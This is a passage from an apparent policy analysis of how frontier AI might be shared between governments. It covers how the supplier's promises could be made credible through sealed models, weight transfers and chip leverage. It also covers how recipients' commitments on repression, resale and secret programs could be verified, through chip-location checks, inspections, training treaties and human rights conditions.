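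Like any copy, a sealed model would become outdated, so the leader could keep its promise never to withdraw it and still let the recipient fall behind. Regular deliveries, as in Stafford and Trager's model, would help because if the leader missed one, the recipient would still have the previous version while it decided what to do. In the bargaining example, having that version might leave the recipient's chance of winning at 0.3 instead of 0.1, and it could then accept a 67 percent risk of a cut-off.

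A copy of the weights is the only transfer possible today that the leader could not revoke. Handing one over would make the promise to share credible, but the leader would also give up control over misuse.

### Leverage over the chip supply

Partners that supply the leader with chips or chipmaking equipment can threaten to stop if it breaks its promise to share. This is the most mature of the hardware options, and Ansari rates controls on chips and chipmaking equipment as "currently deployable." If the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a year without new chips would leave the leader with about 30 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

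But the chips it already has would keep working, so a leader that expected a decisive advantage within three months could ignore the threat. Chip supply is therefore better protection against a gradual betrayal than a sudden one. The United States also has leverage over its suppliers, because the Dutch company ASML uses light sources made in California in its chipmaking machines, and Taiwan depends on American protection. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) describes how Pax Silica, a US-led group, coordinates its members' control of key chip technologies. Working more closely with Washington against China may make it harder for these countries to use the same technologies against the United States.

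China has a different kind of leverage. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The threat worked because both sides expected to keep trading. Such a threat would be less effective against a country whose AI had found substitutes for rare earths.

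### Why friends hedge too

Even close allies have paid for a backup when they depended on American technology. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterward it could still deny the service in a crisis. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the signal in this way. Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway, and opened it for use in 2016. Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that assurances are never fully credible, even among friends.

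The duplication was partly useful. Many phones now use several of these systems at once, so losing GPS would do less harm than it once would have. A backup of this kind also makes a cut-off less tempting, because the country that orders it gains less.

Frontier AI is much harder to duplicate than a satellite navigation system, because satellites remain useful for years while an AI developer has to keep spending more to stay near the frontier. The European Union has only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). A more realistic hedge against losing access is to store an open-weight model at home, with enough chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would keep essential services going, though with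 a model weaker than those at the frontier.

### What each proposal needs

Equal distribution requires transfers that the leader can't reverse. Today that means handing over model weights, and in the 2030s it might mean sealed chips. The recipient would also need computing power in its own territory, new versions on a fixed schedule, and researchers who could resume competing to develop frontier AI. A joint US-Chinese laboratory could meet the last condition, because its Chinese staff would know how the shared model was built and could take that knowledge home. The laboratory would still have to place enough data centers in China for them to use that knowledge there.

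A democracies-first coalition could reassure its own members with existing tools: a law requiring notice and consultation, locally stored fallback models, and the members' control over parts of the chip supply. Its promise to China is much harder to make credible, because the coalition would share only after it had won. To be believed, it would have to give China something irrevocable before it won, which would reduce the lead it wants.

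A single custodian would most need outside control, because if its monopoly succeeded, nobody else could resume the race. Its members could start with split keys and data centers in several countries, neither of which requires new kinds of chips. They would have to act before the custodian got far ahead, while they could still refuse to take part. A rival outside the project would also need a share in the off-switch, and the technology for sharing one is among the least developed.

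## How could receiving governments be held to their side of the bargain?

A supplier of frontier AI would want the receiving government to promise, above all, that it won't use the system for repression, resell or leak it, or run a secret program to build a rival system.

Checking each promise requires different evidence. The developer of a hosted model may notice repression in users' requests, but journalists, exiles and human rights groups are more likely to find the victims. Cloud companies and exporters can look for resale by checking who is really using an account or a chip. A secret frontier program needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and skilled researchers, so inspectors and intelligence agencies would look for those.

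### What would a breach cost the recipient?

As an illustration, if continued access is worth 10 to the recipient and the supplier has a 0.3 probability of catching misuse and ending access, the recipient loses an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 by misusing it. The threat of a cut-off therefore deters only misuse worth less than 3 to the recipient. If an open-weight model could replace 80 percent of the value, the recipient would lose only 2 from a cut-off, and the threat would deter only misuse worth less than 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

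Better monitoring can't fully restore deterrence when the recipient has a good substitute. Even if the supplier caught every case, the threshold would rise only to 2. If it caught 30 percent of cases but punished only half of those, the threshold would be 0.3. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because good behavior no longer guarantees access. If the recipient had no substitute, a 10 percent chance of being cut off while innocent would lower the threshold from 3 to 2.

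A ruler who expects to lose power may value misuse at far more than 10, so the threat is least likely to deter misuse during an uprising, when the ruler is most tempted.

A fallback model helps recipients trust the supplier's promise of continued access, but it also makes their own promises harder to enforce. The supplier could partly solve this by making some access permanent and the rest conditional on good behavior. In the earlier bargaining example, the laggard needed at least a one in three chance of winning a later war. Permanent access would secure that chance, and anything more, such as early access to new versions, could be conditional.

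### Monitoring requests and checking customers

Nobody knows what share of government misuse developers catch, because the known cases are the ones they caught. The 0.3 above is therefore a guess. A supplier could get a better estimate by hiring testers to pose as a security service and counting how often its investigators caught them.

Even when monitoring works, it may reveal only part of a project. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes banned accounts that probably originated in China. Their users had ChatGPT write sales pitches and debug code for tools that monitored social media. The tools ran on other companies' models, so OpenAI could not see the surveillance itself.

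Identity checks can help catch resale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that chip exporters find out who owns a high-risk customer, who runs it, where its computers are and what it plans to do with them. Exporters would then compare the answers with sanctions lists and company records. For example, a small biology laboratory that ordered an enormous amount of computing power would need to explain why it needed so much.

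A determined buyer can get past identity checks by setting up a front company with a plausible business. The Russian and Iranian influence operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* used fake journalists and a think tank, and the people behind such operations can also create a fake customer. Identity checks help even less when the customer is openly a government, because a health ministry, for example, can pass every check and then give its password to the police.

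The Israeli company NSO Group sold Pegasus, its software for breaking into phones, to governments on condition that they use it only against terrorism and serious crime. An English court found in 2021 that agents of Dubai's ruler had used it against his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers. NSO said it had ended the customer's contract, but by then the phones had been hacked.

### Finding the chips

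Since November 19, 2026, US rules have required exporters and data centers to check more closely who uses American AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, counted across linked data centers. The rule also covers chips whose use changes after delivery.

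Under the Commerce Department's rule on AI chip sales, companies must also investigate who indirectly owns their customers, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

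Timing a chip's replies can help prove where it is. A trusted server sends a message that only one particular chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may just be busy.

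Engineers have built a rough prototype of the location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The check doesn't work while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship. A smuggler might also take over one of the servers, or extract a chip's secret key and use it elsewhere. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* describes a way to guard against stolen keys by identifying chips by small physical differences instead. The method correctly recognized up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests.

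Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews Jacob Feldgoise about a study from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five kinds of location check and found that only timed replies and physical inspections were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in all of them timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. The simulation is good evidence about relative cost, but it can't show how smugglers would adapt.

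Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and that one posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that machines actually run.

The United States could also demand that the owner send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy within a day or two. If a recipient had diverted 5 percent of its chips, a request for 50 would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If it had diverted 1 percent, the chance would be 39 percent. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly effective, but the CSET team considers mail-in inspections not secure enough. A recipient might put a missing chip's serial number on another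 chip, so embassy staff would have to test the chips as well as read the labels.

The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering as part of its annual defense bill in November 2026, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The chip industry's trade association called such mandates "potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random, which could give a cheater time to prepare.

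The bill does not require a kill switch, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, so it would help the United States detect diversion but not disable the chips. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show how it is being used. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

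Chip checks are much better at detecting a rival AI program than at detecting repression. Aarne and Petrie observe that illicit large-scale training would require many compromised chips, but a few could be enough to break rules on how a model is adapted or used. A police ministry could therefore misuse a model on a few machines even if every large data center in the country passed inspection.

### Treaties that limit training

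Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would certify how well countries regulate frontier AI. Under a separate agreement, only certified countries could import advanced chips. Companies would report large training runs, and auditors would check data centers against a register of chips. Recipients would have a continuing reason to comply, because they would need new chips every few years. The scheme would work less well if China sold good chips without requiring certification, or if developers no longer needed large data centers.

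Certification would reassure suppliers that a country's laboratories weren't training models in secret, but its government could regulate those laboratories carefully and still spy on its citizens. The agency would need a separate test for repression, and many governments would probably refuse to let it apply one.

The stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), calls for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. It was not designed to police a sharing deal, but a supplier could borrow its methods. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors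 would at first need continuous physical access.

Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cheater would need a much larger cluster to finish sooner, and inspectors might find it. But better algorithms have been reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that pace, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about five months.

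Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests an agreement might also prohibit work on decentralized training, because decentralized training would make secret projects harder to find. This would be an extraordinary restriction on science, and ideas are much easier to hide than data centers.

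Under the draft treaty, a council approves surprise inspections, and its only members at the start are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

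Recipients would probably object to a cap on their training if the supplier could continue its own. Most countries accepted a similarly unequal arrangement in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China would be unlikely to accept the lower status in AI.

### Have human rights conditions worked before?

Governments have long attached human rights conditions to aid, trade and weapons. The effect is hard to measure because donors may favor countries that were already improving.

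In 2017, Allison Carnegie and Nikolay Marinov got around this problem by using the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which rotates on a fixed schedule. When a country holds the presidency while the EU is setting its budget, that country's former colonies tend to get more aid, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Carnegie and Marinov found that this extra aid improved human rights and democracy, but the gains faded once it ended. They credit the conditions attached to the aid, although their method can't fully separate the effect of the conditions from that of the money.

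Emilie Hafner-Burton's study of 177 countries from 1972 to 2002 found that trade agreements that tied benefits to human rights often went along with less repression, while those that only declared support for human rights did not. Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt argued in 2013 that governments willing to accept strict terms were the ones most likely to comply anyway, and found that the agreements had little effect after accounting for this. Strict conditions may therefore do more to identify governments that are likely to comply than to change how governments behave, which would still be useful to an AI supplier.

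Conditions are weaker when the recipient has another partner. In August 2020 the EU withdrew trade preferences covering about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to it, partly because a court had dissolved the main opposition party. Two months later Cambodia signed a free trade agreement with China, and the government did not let the party return.

Suppliers also overlook abuses by useful partners. Richard Nielsen found in 2013 that donors were more likely to cut aid over abuses when they had weak political ties to the recipient government and the abuses were well publicized. In September 2024, while Egypt was helping to mediate between Israel and Hamas, the United States released all $1.3 billion of its yearly military aid to Egypt, waiving human rights conditions on $225 million of it.

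An AI agreement could let an independent panel decide whether a receiving government had breached its terms. The supplier could still ignore a finding of breach, but it would have to publish its reasons. The panel would also protect recipients from a supplier that invented a breach to win a trade dispute.

Arms monitoring is a poor model for AI because American checks on exported weapons mostly cover whether the recipient still has them and keeps them secure, not how it uses them. In 2018, when Guatemala's president wanted to close a United Nations-backed anticorruption commission, Guatemalan forces drove past its offices in jeeps that the United States had donated to fight drug trafficking. An inventory would have found nothing wrong, because the jeeps were not missing.

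### Surveillance that is legal at home

A promise to use AI only lawfully does little to constrain a government that writes its own laws. For example, a Chinese ministry that used a model to enforce the country's ban on teaching children ideas harmful to ethnic unity would be obeying Chinese law. International law is only a partial alternative. The main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, but China has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE have not joined it.

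An agreement could list forbidden uses, such as identifying peaceful protesters, ranking citizens by loyalty or tracking people because of their religion. Investigators could recognize these more easily than violations of a general ban on "repression," though a government might still describe a protester as a terrorist. The list would also have to bind democracies, since they use facial recognition at protests too. Otherwise recipients could fairly object that the supplier would not accept the same restriction on its own sovereignty.

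Monitoring also raises a privacy problem. A company that reads a foreign ministry's requests may see medical records, police investigations and military weaknesses. A 2018 US law lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad. Even location checks may look like espionage to a recipient. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip.

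Some checks reveal much less. Belfield describes a test in which auditors send a challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditors learn nothing about the data it is processing. But auditors who can't see the data can't tell whether it comes from police files or medical records. Software inside the country could look for repression by screening requests and sending only suspicious ones to a neutral inspector. Both sides would have to trust the software and the inspector, and the receiving government would still be letting an outsider read some of its secrets.

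### When the government changes

After a coup, a supplier may have only days to act. In August 2021 the Taliban reportedly captured American devices for scanning Afghans' fingerprints and irises. Cutting off a hosted model would be much easier than recovering such devices, but the new government would still get any files the old one had compiled.

Foreign governments are often slow to call a military takeover a coup because the label can have legal consequences. US law, for example, restricts aid after a coup. When Egypt's army removed the elected president in July 2013, the African Union suspended Egypt within two days, while the Obama administration decided not to say whether it had been a coup. In 2023 the United States took more than two months to call the takeover in Niger a coup.

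Suppliers could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance on what would trigger restrictions, such as a country's suspension from a regional organization. The African Union did not suspend Chad after its army took power in 2021, so an independent panel should also be able to trigger them. Suppliers should then immediately freeze access for the army, police and intelligence services, and halt new versions and deliveries. Hospitals and schools should keep their access unless there is evidence that the new rulers are misusing it, because cutting them off would harm patients and students who were not responsible for the coup.

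An election needs a different response, because a fairly elected government has the same claim to the agreement as the one it replaced, even if the supplier dislikes its policies. The supplier could tie sensitive access to specific safeguards, such as independent courts and warrants for surveillance. A new government that abolished them would lose that access but would know in advance how to regain it.

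### What is enforceable at each level of access?

The supplier's ability to enforce a promise falls sharply once the model runs outside its control.

| Form of access | Who could notice repression? | Who could notice resale or a leak? | What could the supplier do about a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and income | Auditors, journalists and victims | Auditors, for money and goods | Stop future deliveries |
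| Monitored hosted access | The developer, from some requests; victims and journalists | The developer, from unusual use of accounts | Suspend particular users or the whole country at once |
| Private use of a sealed model | Victims, whistleblowers and journalists | Inspectors, if they find broken seals or missing chips | Withhold repairs and new versions, unless it has promised them |
| A copy of the weights | Victims, whistleblowers and journalists | Perhaps nobody until the copy appears elsewhere | Withhold chips, aid or trade |
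| A vote over training and deployment | The same people as for whatever AI the country uses | Other members, if project secrets appear elsewhere | Suspend the vote, if the agreement allows it |

Checks for a secret rival program are much the same at every level of sharing, because inspectors look for chips and researchers whatever model the country already uses. But inspectors would have less time to find a program that started from a copy of the supplier's weights, since the recipient could build on that model instead of training its own from scratch.
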